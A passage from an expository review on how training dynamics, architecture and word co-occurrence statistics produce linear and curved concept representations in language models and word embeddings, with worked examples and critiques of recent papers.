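Their log-odds theorem covers the case where the odds of one value over the other are always the same, as they are when the concepts are independent. If the model has learned these odds, f(d)·Δ is the same number for every pair of tokens, in any context that leaves the concept open. All the Δs then have the same component in the subspace that these context vectors span. The argument doesn't involve gradient descent, and theories of word embeddings use similar arguments.

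The condition is stronger than it looks because it includes pairs that the context rules out. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", both "man" and "woman" have probability zero in the simplified picture, so the data contain no odds to match. The theorem also does not constrain the part of Δ outside the span of the context vectors. For correlated concepts, Jiang and colleagues prove the weaker result that if a concept depends directly on k others, the constrained parts of its Δs lie in a subspace of at most 2ᵏ dimensions (eight for k = 3). This is closer to the low-dimensional subspaces of the generalised hypothesis than to a single direction per concept.

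In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) give a reason to doubt that the training algorithm matters. Suppose that in one model the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". They prove that, under suitable conditions, the same holds in every model that gives the same next-token probabilities. Gradient descent can then affect such properties only by leading to slightly different probabilities, which it can do when the correct probability is zero.

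### Tokens that never occur

A softmax with finite inputs never outputs exactly zero. If a context fixes the gender as female, "king" should have probability zero, which would require f(d)·Δ to be infinite. Training can always lower the loss a little more by making the vectors longer, and many directions of growth would take the loss to zero.

Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the problem. They take one context that fixes only the chosen concept to 1, with vector f₁, and another that fixes only this concept to 0, with vector f₀. The loss for one pair of tokens is

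L(Δ) = exp(−Δ·f₁) + exp(Δ·f₀).

They hold f₁ and f₀ fixed and train only the token vectors. Their gradient-descent theorem states that the cosine between any two Δs for the concept then tends to 1, so the Δs become parallel.

The proof rests on a result about linear classifiers from Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They consider examples x₁, …, x_N for which some vector w makes every w·xₙ positive, and a loss such as Σₙ exp(−w·xₙ). Gradient descent then gives

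w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector ŵ is the shortest one for which every ŵ·xₙ is at least 1. Its direction is known as the max-margin direction, because it leaves the widest gap between the classifier's boundary and the nearest example.

This happens because each example contributes exp(−w·xₙ)xₙ to the update, so as w grows, the examples with the smallest w·xₙ come to dominate. In Jiang and colleagues' setup, the "examples" are f₁ and −f₀, which are the same for every pair of tokens. Each Δ is therefore trained on the same classification task and ends up pointing the same way, wherever it started.

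A two-dimensional case shows the process. Let f₁ = (1, 0) and f₀ = (0, −1), so that the loss for Δ = (D₁, D₂) is exp(−D₁) + exp(−D₂). With very small steps, D₁ grows at the rate exp(−D₁), which gives D₁(t) = ln(t + exp(D₁(0))), and D₂ follows the same rule. Here are two difference vectors that start at right angles:

| Training time t | First Δ | Second Δ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 3.00) | 0 |
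| 1 | (3.05, 0.69) | (0.69, 3.05) | 0.43 |
| 10 | (3.40, 2.40) | (2.40, 3.40) | 0.94 |
| 100 | (4.79, 4.62) | (4.62, 4.79) | 0.999 |

The larger coordinate hardly moves because its term in the loss is already small, and the smaller one catches up. Both vectors turn towards (1, 1), the max-margin direction. A low loss alone would not make them parallel, since (2s, s) and (s, 2s) also bring the loss to zero as s grows, but the cosine between them stays at 0.8.

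This example favours the theorem because f₁ and f₀ span the whole plane. In a larger space, gradient descent does not change the part of Δ perpendicular to both, and that part matters less only because the rest grows. If we add a third coordinate and start the two vectors at (0, 0, 3) and (0, 0, −3), their cosine is 0.65 at t = 100 and does not reach 0.99 until about t = 10¹³. If the third coordinates start at 0.3 and −0.3 instead, it reaches 0.99 at about t = 19. This agrees with the rates Soudry and colleagues derive, in which the loss falls like 1/t but the cosine's distance from 1 shrinks only like 1/(log t)². In a stream with thousands of dimensions, this mechanism would work in a reasonable time only if the vectors started small.

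*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) combines the two kinds of constraint. The context vectors are again fixed, and gradient descent trains only the output matrix. After the context "She is excellent at her role as a", "doctor" or "lawyer" might occur at various frequencies, but "run" never does. If the context vectors allow the loss to approach its minimum, the output matrix splits into two perpendicular parts. One part settles at finite values that give the right log-odds among the tokens that occur after each context. The other grows without limit in the direction that best separates these tokens from those that never occur. The data determine the finite part, but the direction of the growing part depends on the algorithm.

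Soudry and colleagues emphasise that the max-margin bias is specific to gradient descent and that Adam, a widely used variant that adapts the step size for each weight, changes it. The Δs for a concept may still be parallel under Adam, because the classification task is the same for all of them. Any algorithm whose final direction doesn't depend on the starting point would make them parallel, though perhaps in a different direction from the one gradient descent finds.

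In a real model the context vectors also change during training. Jiang and colleagues first consider two vectors u and v with the loss exp(−u·v). With step size η and current loss L, a gradient step adds ηLv to u and ηLu to v. This multiplies u + v by 1 + ηL and u − v by 1 − ηL, so the sum grows, the difference shrinks, and the vectors turn towards each other. Jiang and colleagues extend this argument to show that the Δs become parallel to each other and to f₁ − f₀. The proof assumes that the vectors start perpendicular and equal in length, which is nearly true of random vectors in a high-dimensional space.

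### Simulations and LLaMA-2

Jiang and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with randomly linked concepts. They used 3 to 7 concepts when training covered every combination, and 10 or 12 when it left some out. Each vector came from a lookup table and had as many dimensions as there were concepts. The model saw some of the concept values and had to predict the full set. The next table gives average cosines between difference vectors for the same concept. The last column compares token differences with context differences.

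| Training set-up | Tokens | Contexts | Tokens and contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations, stochastic gradient descent | 0.972–0.997 | 0.971–0.985 | 0.973–0.990 |
| All combinations, Adam | 0.910–0.996 | 0.918–0.977 | 0.926–0.983 |
| Some contexts missing, 10 concepts | 0.957–0.974 | 0.915–0.946 | 0.934–0.959 |
| Some contexts and tokens missing, 10 concepts | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| Some contexts and tokens missing, 12 concepts | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

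The concepts became nearly linear even though the random probabilities generally broke the condition of the log-odds theorem. Results with Adam were similar, as expected if the exact form of the bias matters little. Results were weakest when some combinations of concepts had no token, which is also the most realistic case. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these larger problems needed more training, or that the extra zero probabilities pulled the vectors in other directions.

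The simulations do not show that gradient descent was the cause. With seven concepts, the model had to place 128 token vectors in seven dimensions, so it may have needed one shared direction per concept to fit the probabilities. Jiang and colleagues also tried fewer dimensions, which made the vectors only slightly less parallel. A run with many spare dimensions would be a better test, because the model could then fit the data without sharing directions.

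In LLaMA-2-7B, the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same contexts aligned better with the French–Spanish difference between tokens than with token differences for unrelated concepts. Winograd sentences come in pairs that differ by a word or two, such as "it is too wide" and "it is too narrow". For these, the average cosine between context and token differences was 0.042 when both came from the same pair and 0.011 when they came from different pairs. The highest cosine between the sentence pairs and 27 general concepts, such as small–big and male–female, was 0.311.

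These results go in the predicted direction, but the effect is small. A cosine of 0.042 corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees, and random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines with a magnitude of about 0.016. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the effect is small because language is complex and some concepts need more than one dimension. The comparison tests only whether the two sides align, and other causes could produce the same alignment.

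Parallel directions can also arise without a softmax. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solve the training of a two-layer linear network with squared loss, assuming that the output weights are always optimal for the current features. The data have two concepts, shape and colour. The average activation for each combination splits into perpendicular parts: one for shape, one for colour and one for their interaction. The difference between squares and circles is then proportional to S + I for red objects and S − I for blue ones, where S is the shape part and I the interaction. If ν is the squared length of I divided by that of S, the cosine between the two differences is

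(1 − ν) / (1 + ν).

Yang and colleagues show that ν ends at √(νₓν_y), where νₓ and ν_y are the same ratio for the inputs and for the targets. If both are 0.25, the final cosine is 0.6, and it reaches 1 only if the inputs or the targets have no interaction. In an image network that they trained on pictures of 3D shapes, the cosine rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1. Gradient descent can therefore make concept directions partly parallel under a different loss, and how parallel they become depends on the data.

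### What a fixed readout requires

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, attribute linear structure to the architecture instead, specifically to the matrices through which a transformer passes on information. These are the unembedding and the matrices that carry information between tokens in an attention head. They call a feature "communicable" if it has the same value in more than one context and one fixed weighted sum of a matrix's outputs recovers it in every context. In symbols, there is a list of weights φ such that, for every context c, φᵀWh(c) depends only on the feature's value, where W is the matrix and h(c) is the activation.

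Their Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem states that the part of h(c) relevant to such a feature lies in the same subspace for every context. For the proof, let w = Wᵀφ, so the feature is w·h(c). If two contexts have the same value of w·h(c), their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Saurez and colleagues split each activation into a relevant part, which has the same dot product with w as the whole activation, and a remainder perpendicular to w. The subspace is the span of the relevant parts.

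Most of this conclusion follows from the definition. For any vector w and any activations, even random ones, the components along w all lie on one line. If "relevant" means the component along w, the theorem is true with or without training. If the relevant part can also include directions perpendicular to w, the split is no longer unique, and the subspace could be the entire space.

Limiting the theorem to features that pass through the unembedding excludes very little. The vocabulary has far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so weighted sums of the unembedding's rows can normally produce any vector w. A communicable feature is therefore one that a linear probe can read perfectly. The theorem does not explain why a network would have such features.

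A fixed readout also leaves much of the geometry undetermined. Suppose the readout vector w = (1, 0) measures whether a text is in French. In one region, switching to French moves the activation by (1, 5), and in another it moves it by (1, −5). The readout changes by 1 in both cases, yet the two movements have a cosine of −0.92. The feature is readable in both regions even though it has no single direction of change, and the local patches there can have different orientations. The readout fixes only the first coordinate, while the bias that Jiang and colleagues describe would reduce the disagreement in the second.

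The unembedding requires the log-odds between any two tokens to be a weighted sum of the final activation's components, whichever algorithm trained the model. If a model stores information in a curved or tangled form earlier on, it must convert whatever affects the prediction into a linearly readable form before the last matrix. This requirement applies only to the final layer and to information that the prediction uses. If it were the main cause of linear structure, one would expect the clearest linear structure just before the unembedding, rather than in the middle layers, where the experiments that Lee and colleagues review tend to find it.

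Saurez and colleagues also predict that the activation for a word like "France" points in the direction of the feature it names. They compared the outputs of attention heads for class names with those for phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In LLaMA3-8B, a name had a higher cosine similarity with its own class than with other classes in 86 to 98 per cent of heads, depending on the dataset. Classifying phrases by their closest name, with no training, was 84 per cent accurate on six classes of animals and 52 per cent accurate on six emotions. These scores may be inflated because they come from the best single head for each task. GPT-2 Small scored 25 and 17 per cent on the same tasks, where guessing would score about 17. It has the same kinds of matrices, so the architecture alone does not ensure that names and phrases share a direction.

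### Replacing the linear output

In their most direct test, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual unembedding. They also trained a linear probe on the same activations, without letting it affect the network. In some runs the MLP reached about 95 per cent accuracy on held-out problems, while the probe reached only about 20 per cent (chance is about 1 per cent). In other runs, which differed only in their random starting point, the representations of the numbers formed a circle and the probe succeeded too.

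A linear output can decode a position on a circle by giving each answer its own direction. If the activation is (cos θ, sin θ) and answer k has direction (cos θₖ, sin θₖ), their dot product is cos(θ − θₖ), which is largest for the right answer. With 97 evenly spaced answers, neighbours are 3.7 degrees apart, and the best score exceeds the next by only 0.002. The model would need long vectors or several circles to assign the right answer a high probability.

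The experiment shows that a transformer can solve this task without making the answer linearly readable just before the output layer. Training also sometimes produces a circle when the output layer does not require one, which suggests that something else in the task or in training favours circles. Saurez and colleagues do not report how often the circles formed.

They present the result as evidence against the training-dynamics explanation, since Jiang and colleagues hold that linear structure does not depend on the architecture. But that theory assumes that probabilities come from dot products between context and token vectors. When an MLP produces the output, this is true only of the MLP's last hidden layer. The theory therefore makes no prediction about the MLP's inputs, which are the activations the probe examined, so both explanations allow the probe to fail. Testing between them would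 require keeping the linear output and changing the training algorithm, or repeating the swap in a larger model and measuring the direction of each feature as well as the probe's accuracy.

### Addition is not linearity

Saurez and colleagues also list the additive residual stream among their assumptions. Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, objects to arguments based on this additivity. A late activation is the sum of the updates from all the earlier layers, but this does not help to predict the effect of a change. If we add a vector v to the stream at one layer, every later layer receives a different input and computes a different update. The final activation then changes by v plus the changes in all of those updates.

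A layer that only adds to the residual stream can still change its output by different amounts for the same change in input. Suppose the stream holds a single number h, and the layer adds max(0, h) to it. Inputs of −1, 1 and 3 then give outputs of −1, 2 and 6. Adding 2 to the input raises the output by 3 when the input starts at −1, and by 4 when it starts at 1.

Hewitt notes that a network without residual connections is "linear" in the same empty sense. Its activation is also a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with weight 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest. An MLP begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, but this doesn't make the linearity useful, since what follows can be a complicated non-linear function. Only the last layer is usefully linear, because log-probabilities there are linear in the activation, apart from a term that is the same for every token.

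Hewitt's argument concerns what the architecture guarantees, not what training produces. Adding vectors to the residual stream often does change a model's behaviour in the intended way, and Hewitt suggests that optimisation may be the reason. Residual connections probably make it easier for gradient descent to find functions that use the stream additively. An early layer's update goes straight into the final sum, so the unembedding matrix acts on it directly as well as through the later layers. The loss can therefore reward an early layer for writing in a direction that the unembedding already uses. The output can influence the middle layers in this way, but this is a tendency of training that the architecture does not require.

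### Whether parallel directions survive long training

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) found a case where more training weakened parallel directions, although it might be expected to strengthen them if gradient descent favours them. They start from the observation that most long contexts appear only once in a training set, so each has just one observed next token. For tasks with one correct label per example and equally common labels, theory predicts that long training leads to neural collapse, where all examples with the same label end up at one point and the points for different labels are equally far apart. If a red circle, a red square and a blue star each had their own label, the red circle would be no closer to the red square than to the blue star.

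Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on three artificial languages. In the simplest, an input has a unique number, a shade of colour and a variety of shape, such as "768, dark red, small circle". The answer is one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The labels themselves don't indicate that "red circle" and "red square" have something in common. They compared the similarities between the final activations for all 800 inputs with two patterns, one based on the number of attributes that two inputs share and the other based only on whether they have the same label.

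Early in training, the activations followed the shared attributes, with a correlation close to 1 in some models. This correlation fell over 10,000 passes through the data, while the match with the label pattern rose. The early structure remained when the researchers left out all pairs with the same label, so it was not just a side effect of same-label examples clustering together. The other two languages, whose grammars had 100 and 16 labels, showed the same rise and fall, though the fall was weaker in the 16-label language, especially in narrow models.

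This change distinguishes between the two explanations. In the attribute pattern, an activation is a colour vector plus a shape vector, so the difference between red and blue is the same for every shape and the cosine between these differences is 1. After full collapse, the difference between "red circle" and "blue circle" is perpendicular to the one between "red square" and "blue square", so the cosine is 0. A fixed weighted sum can still separate red from blue perfectly, because a flat boundary can divide eight equally spaced points in seven dimensions into any two groups. A linear readout works with both patterns, so the readout cannot explain why training produced the parallel directions before removing them.

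The result is consistent with the theorem of Jiang and colleagues, which also requires contexts that fix one concept and leave others open. A context that fixed only red would treat all the red labels alike, but every input in the colour language determines a single label. The early structure must have come from the inputs, where each shade of red appears with all four shapes. Zhao and colleagues support this with a simpler model that adds up word vectors, rescales the sum to length one and applies a linear output. They prove that the first gradient step, under certain starting conditions, moves the similarities towards the attribute pattern, and that the similarities have the collapsed pattern when the loss is as low as possible. Without the rescaling, training ends in an attribute pattern.

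Several differences between large language models and the small models in these experiments should slow or prevent the collapse. Large language models are typically trained on most of their text about once, whereas the small models went through the same examples 10,000 times. Short contexts also recur with different next tokens, which gives the model information about which tokens are alike. Full collapse requires roughly as many dimensions as labels, but a language model may have 50,000 tokens and only 4,000 dimensions. Even in the small models, collapse was generally strongest near the output, and earlier layers sometimes kept more of the attribute structure. Training may therefore end while a language model's parallel directions are still intact, but Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens when the data are always new.

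## How word statistics produce straight and curved features

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, regularities in the inputs produced the early parallel directions. Ordinary text has regularities too. For example, "king" and "man" appear near many of the same words, and "December" appears near "January" more often than near "July". If such regularities already have a simple shape, a model that reproduces them will have that shape too, and the training algorithm will account for less of it.

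Word embedding models are the simplest place to test this. The best known, word2vec, gives each word a vector and trains the vectors so that words that often occur close together have large dot products. It has no attention or MLPs and learns only from how often pairs of words occur together.

### One direction at a time

Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability of finding words i and j within a few words of each other. If words were independent, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, measure the departure from independence with the matrix

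M\*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

M\* is 0 when two words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 when they occur together three times as often as that, −1 when they do so a third as often, and −2 when they never do. Near zero, M\* is almost the same as log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ), the pointwise mutual information (PMI), but PMI is minus infinity for pairs that never occur together.

Karkada and colleagues simplify word2vec by keeping only the first terms of the loss's Taylor series around zero and weighting the word pairs so that all count equally. Training then minimises ‖WWᵀ − M\*‖², where each row of W is one word's vector of d numbers. This is the total squared difference between the word vectors' dot products and the entries of M\*.

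An eigenvector of M\* is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by M\* merely rescales, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. The best d-dimensional solution is

W = Φ√Λ,

where the columns of Φ are the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues (which must be positive) and Λ holds those eigenvalues. Word i therefore has the coordinates √λ₁φ₁(i), √λ₂φ₂(i) and so on. Rotating all the vectors together gives an equally good solution.

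Gradient descent reaches this solution one eigenvector at a time. Let a be the sum of the squared coordinates along one eigenvector, starting from a small value a₀. With very small steps, it follows

da/dt = a(λ − a),

so it grows exponentially at first and levels off at λ. It is about halfway there at time (1/λ) ln(λ/a₀). Take a₀ = 0.0001 and eigenvalues of 10, 5 and 1. The halfway times are 1.2, 2.2 and 9.2. At t = 4, the first two directions have passed 99.9 per cent of their final size and the third has reached 0.5 per cent, so the vectors for the entire vocabulary lie almost exactly in a plane. Further training adds one dimension after another until all d are in use. Stopping early therefore leaves a flat subspace with few dimensions, and so does choosing a small d.

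Karkada and colleagues compared the simplified model with word2vec on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, using 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. The leading directions corresponded to biography, government and geography in both, while the hundredth had no clear meaning. On a standard test of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", word2vec scored 68.0 per cent and the simplified model 65.1. Computing the eigenvectors of M\* directly, without training, gave 66.3 per cent.

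That last figure is good evidence that the data can produce the geometry without gradient descent. But the same calculation on PMI scored only 8.4 per cent, even though PMI is the optimum of word2vec's loss when the dimension is unlimited. Word pairs that hardly ever occur together have huge negative PMI values, which dominate the fit. Gradient descent never gets near those values in a realistic time. Training therefore helps determine which summary of the word statistics the vectors reproduce.

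Adding directions does not always make a concept straighter. Differences such as "went" minus "going" lie mostly along a few leading eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues found that as training adds directions, the part these differences share first becomes clearer, and then noise starts to obscure it. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in parallel directions. Analogy scores need not fall as the noise grows, because the words also move further apart and the right answer can remain the nearest.

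### Yes/no attributes and parallelograms

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) aims to explain why "king" minus "man" should equal "queen" minus "woman". Its model describes each word by a list of yes/no attributes, each of which independently affects which words appear nearby. The ratio Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ is then a product with one factor per attribute. In the symmetric version of the model, the factor is 1 + s if the two words agree on the attribute and 1 − s if they differ, where s is the attribute's strength.

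Suppose royalty has strength 0.6 and gender 0.3. "King" and "queen" then occur together 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 times as often as chance predicts, "king" and "man" 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52 times, and "king" and "woman" 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 times. With only these four words, the eigenvectors are four patterns of plus and minus signs, whether we use PMI or M\*:

| Pattern | King | Queen | Man | Woman | Eigenvalue, PMI | Eigenvalue, M\* |
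|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royalty | + | + | − | − | 2.77 | 2.57 |
| Gender | + | − | + | − | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| Combination | + | − | − | + | 0 | 0.09 |
| Same for all | + | + | + | + | −1.08 | −0.94 |

The last pattern shifts all four words by the same amount, so it cannot affect the differences between them. With PMI, the coordinates along the royalty and gender patterns are (0.83, 0.56) for "king", (0.83, −0.56) for "queen", (−0.83, 0.56) for "man" and (−0.83, −0.56) for "woman". These are the corners of a rectangle, and both "king" minus "man" and "queen" minus "woman" equal (1.67, 0).

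The parallelogram is exact because the logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum, with no term for the combination of royalty and gender. In the model, this holds for any number of attributes of any strength. The log-odds theorem of Jiang and colleagues relies on the same independence between attributes.

With M\*, the combination pattern has a small eigenvalue. If the vectors included it fully, the cosine between "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" would be 0.84 instead of 1. But training learns this pattern last. Starting again from 0.0001, royalty is halfway to its final size at t = 4, gender at t = 9 and the combination at t = 72, so the two gender differences are practically parallel for most of that time.

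Real attributes are rarely independent, and most combinations of them have no word. To test whether analogies still emerge under these conditions, Korchinski and colleagues multiplied the co-occurrences by random noise and deleted 85 per cent of the words from a vocabulary with 12 attributes. The analogies still emerged. They also remain after removing the co-occurrences of the pairs that make up an analogy, such as "king" and "queen", because royalty and gender affect how these words occur with the rest of the vocabulary.

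### Twelve months on a circle

Months differ by time of year rather than by yes/no attributes. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months occur together on Wikipedia depends mainly on the time between them. They call this translation symmetry, and it is enough to produce a circle in the model's representations of the months.

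Number the months 1 to 12, and let M\*ᵢⱼ = C(i − j), where C repeats every 12 months and is the same forwards and backwards. Consider the list of numbers cos(2πnj/12), with one entry for each month j and n a whole number. Multiplying it by M\* gives, for month i,

Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πnj/12) = Σₘ C(m) cos(2πn(i − m)/12) = λₙ cos(2πni/12),

with λₙ = Σₘ C(m) cos(2πnm/12). The first step substitutes m = i − j. The second expands the cosine of a difference, and the sine terms cancel because C(m) = C(−m). The cosine wave is therefore an eigenvector, and the same argument gives the sine wave the same eigenvalue. For n from 1 to 5, such a pair gives month i the coordinates

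√(λₙ/6) · (cos(2πni/12), sin(2πni/12)).

For n = 1, these are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order.

Higher values of n add ripples. If C is 1 at distance zero and halves with each month of separation, λ₁ is 1.98, λ₂ is 0.98 and λ₃ is 0.61. Once we subtract the average month, the first plane holds 44 per cent of the variation, and the second, in which the months go round the circle twice, holds another 22 per cent. A plot of the two leading directions shows a plain circle, and adding more directions makes the curve wobble.

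The months therefore lie along a curve in a flat subspace, as the weekdays do. The words in the royalty example also lie in a flat subspace, but they differ along straight lines. In both cases the eigenvectors span the subspace, and the pattern of co-occurrence determines the shape the words form within it. The months' subspace is also local in one sense, since it is centred on the average month and describes how the months differ from each other.

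Years do not wrap around, so the years form an open curve and their waves have frequencies that are not whole numbers. If C falls exponentially over a distance σ, the wave with frequency k has amplitude √(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)), so low-frequency waves have the largest amplitudes. The Wikipedia vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves, apart from kinks at the two world wars, which have so many Wikipedia articles that the years are no longer interchangeable. The same reasoning predicts low-frequency waves across a map for US states.

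Curves of this kind also explain why linear probes work well on features that are not straight. A weighted sum of sine and cosine waves can approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series, so a probe can read the year from the waves. Karkada and colleagues prove that with r waves the probe's squared error falls at least as fast as 1/r for a single quantity such as the year, and at least as fast as 1/√r for positions on a map. A successful probe for a number is therefore weak evidence that the model stores the number along one direction.

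*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument beyond rings and lines to other symmetries, with the circle as a special case. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) applies it to trees of categories, where M\* falls as the number of steps between two words grows. One leading eigenvector separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The broad splits have larger eigenvalues, so word2vec should learn them first.

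### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

The months can still form a circle without information about how often they occur together. Karkada and colleagues simulated the removal of every sentence that contains two months by setting all the month–month entries of M\* to zero, the value for pairs that occur together at the rate of chance. They then recomputed the word vectors but did not retrain a language model. With 25,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between them were close to the original ones.

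The information comes from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". When the researchers kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, still without the month–month entries, the circle reappeared. The numbers "one" to "seventeen" did not have this effect.

Karkada and colleagues explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year t. Each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is Pᵢ(1 + g(t − tᵢ)), where g is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If the words are otherwise independent, averaging over t gives

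Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K depends only on the gap between the peaks. Translation symmetry is then a consequence of the season and no longer an assumption. With N seasonal words, the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to N, while the deletion alters only 144 entries of the matrix. In a large vocabulary the leading eigenvectors hardly notice it.

The result depends on the number of dimensions. With many more dimensions, the vectors could fit the deleted entries more closely, and the circle would be less likely to survive. Limited capacity therefore helps preserve the circle by forcing the model to keep the patterns that many words share.

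### What the training algorithm still decides

So far each word has had one vector, but word2vec normally trains two, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words. If these vectors are the rows of W and W′ respectively, the loss depends only on the product WW′ᵀ, so it stays the same when we replace W by WA and W′ by W′(A⁻¹)ᵀ for any invertible matrix A. Such a change can squash the months' circle into a thin ellipse, but it keeps flat subspaces flat and parallel differences parallel.

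The data and the loss thus determine the subspace and the parallelograms, but not whether the circle is round. In the version that the 2026 paper by Karkada and colleagues analyses, the circle is round because of the starting point and gradient descent. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps WᵀW − W′ᵀW′ constant. If W′ starts as a rotated copy of W, this difference starts at zero and stays there, so neither matrix can become stretched relative to the other. A transformer's final activations and unembedding can similarly be stretched in compensating ways without changing the logits, which depend only on their dot products.

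The order of learning depends on the loss as well as the data. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) studies a simplified next-token model whose context vectors can take any value. With a squared loss, gradient descent learns the main directions of the data in sequence, but with a suitably weighted squared loss it learns them all at once. Vectors that fill only a few dimensions early in training therefore result from both the statistics and the loss.

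### Word statistics inside transformers

A transformer's activation for a word depends on the whole context, so none of these proofs apply to it directly, and the evidence for a connection is empirical. Karkada and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia, derived the curves for months and years, and compared them with activations from Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as "In the year 1776". The months formed a circle and the years an open, rippled curve, much as predicted. The match is more impressive because they fitted nothing to Gemma, though they judged it largely by eye.

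Word statistics of this kind do not explain some of the observed effects. Gemma splits years into digits, so years with the same last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had similar activations. The word vector for "May" lies off the circle because "may" is also a verb. When the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle in Gemma becomes rounder from layer to layer, which a theory with one vector per word cannot describe.

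The derivation gives twelve points on a circle and nothing between them, so it is compatible with the finding by Gupta and colleagues that weekday activations form seven separate clusters. Other concepts may be more continuous. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that when researchers moved activations step by step along the curves for colour and temperature, the models' answers changed smoothly. Numbers also show something close to translation symmetry. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) reports that the similarity between the components for two numbers below about 800 depends mostly on the gap between them.

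Attention may carry the word statistics into a transformer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds that the average attention from one token to another over a large body of text correlates strongly with how often the two occur together. On average, then, attention mixes information between words that share contexts, roughly as word2vec does.

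*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) followed the unembedding of the open Pythia models through training. The unembedding reorganised between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through, and during that window linear probes on its rows became able to identify broad categories of words, such as names of animals. This timing is also what one would expect if the models learned simple word statistics first, although the study did not test whether they learned the eigenvectors of M\* in order.

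How often two words occur together also matters for factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. Such a relation is linear if one matrix and offset, estimated from the Jacobian on eight examples, work for all its subjects. One test is to edit a subject's activation with this map and see whether the model gives another subject's answer. In OLMo-7B, the success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the relation's subjects and objects appeared together in pretraining. It correlated less with how often the subjects (0.66) or the objects (0.59) appeared overall.

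Above a certain average number of joint appearances, the edits succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on average:

| Model | Joint appearances needed |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

The stage of training made little difference. Relations that had passed the threshold after 41 billion tokens were very likely to be linear already. The apparent advantage of the larger models is tentative because the comparison covers only three models.

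A model can also know a relation without representing it linearly. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly in 84 per cent of cases, but the edits worked in only 44 per cent. These stars and constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average. The theory based on M\* does not predict a threshold, because M\* divides out word frequency. Sampling noise may link frequency to linearity, because rare pairs give a much less reliable pattern to learn from. A count of 21 has a typical random error of about 22 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a count of 2,000.

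### Counting characters

Some curved features do not correspond to words. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a curve to count characters in the line-breaking task of Gurnee and colleagues. This count is not a token and has no row in M\*. The model computes it from the lengths of the tokens in the line, so the curve's shape must come from something other than co-occurrence.

Gurnee and colleagues attribute the curve to the need to distinguish nearby counts, over a range of about 150, when deciding whether the next word fits. A straight line would either crowd the counts together or make some activations very long. Extra length wouldn't help much, because the layers receive normalised activations. Scaling every point on a straight line to length one maps the line onto at most half a circle, which leaves an average of 1.2 degrees per count. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would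 separate them clearly but require 150 dimensions.

A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise. Spread 150 counts around a circle of radius one, and neighbours are 2.4 degrees apart. Now add a second plane in which the same counts go round five times, and rescale:

p(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 5θ, sin 5θ) / √2.

Every point still has length one, but neighbours are now 8.6 degrees apart. The drawback is that the points for some distant counts are also similar. The dot product between two points is −0.10 when they are 15 counts apart but rises again to 0.65 at 30 counts. Gurnee and colleagues saw a weaker form of this pattern in Claude's activations and call it ringing.

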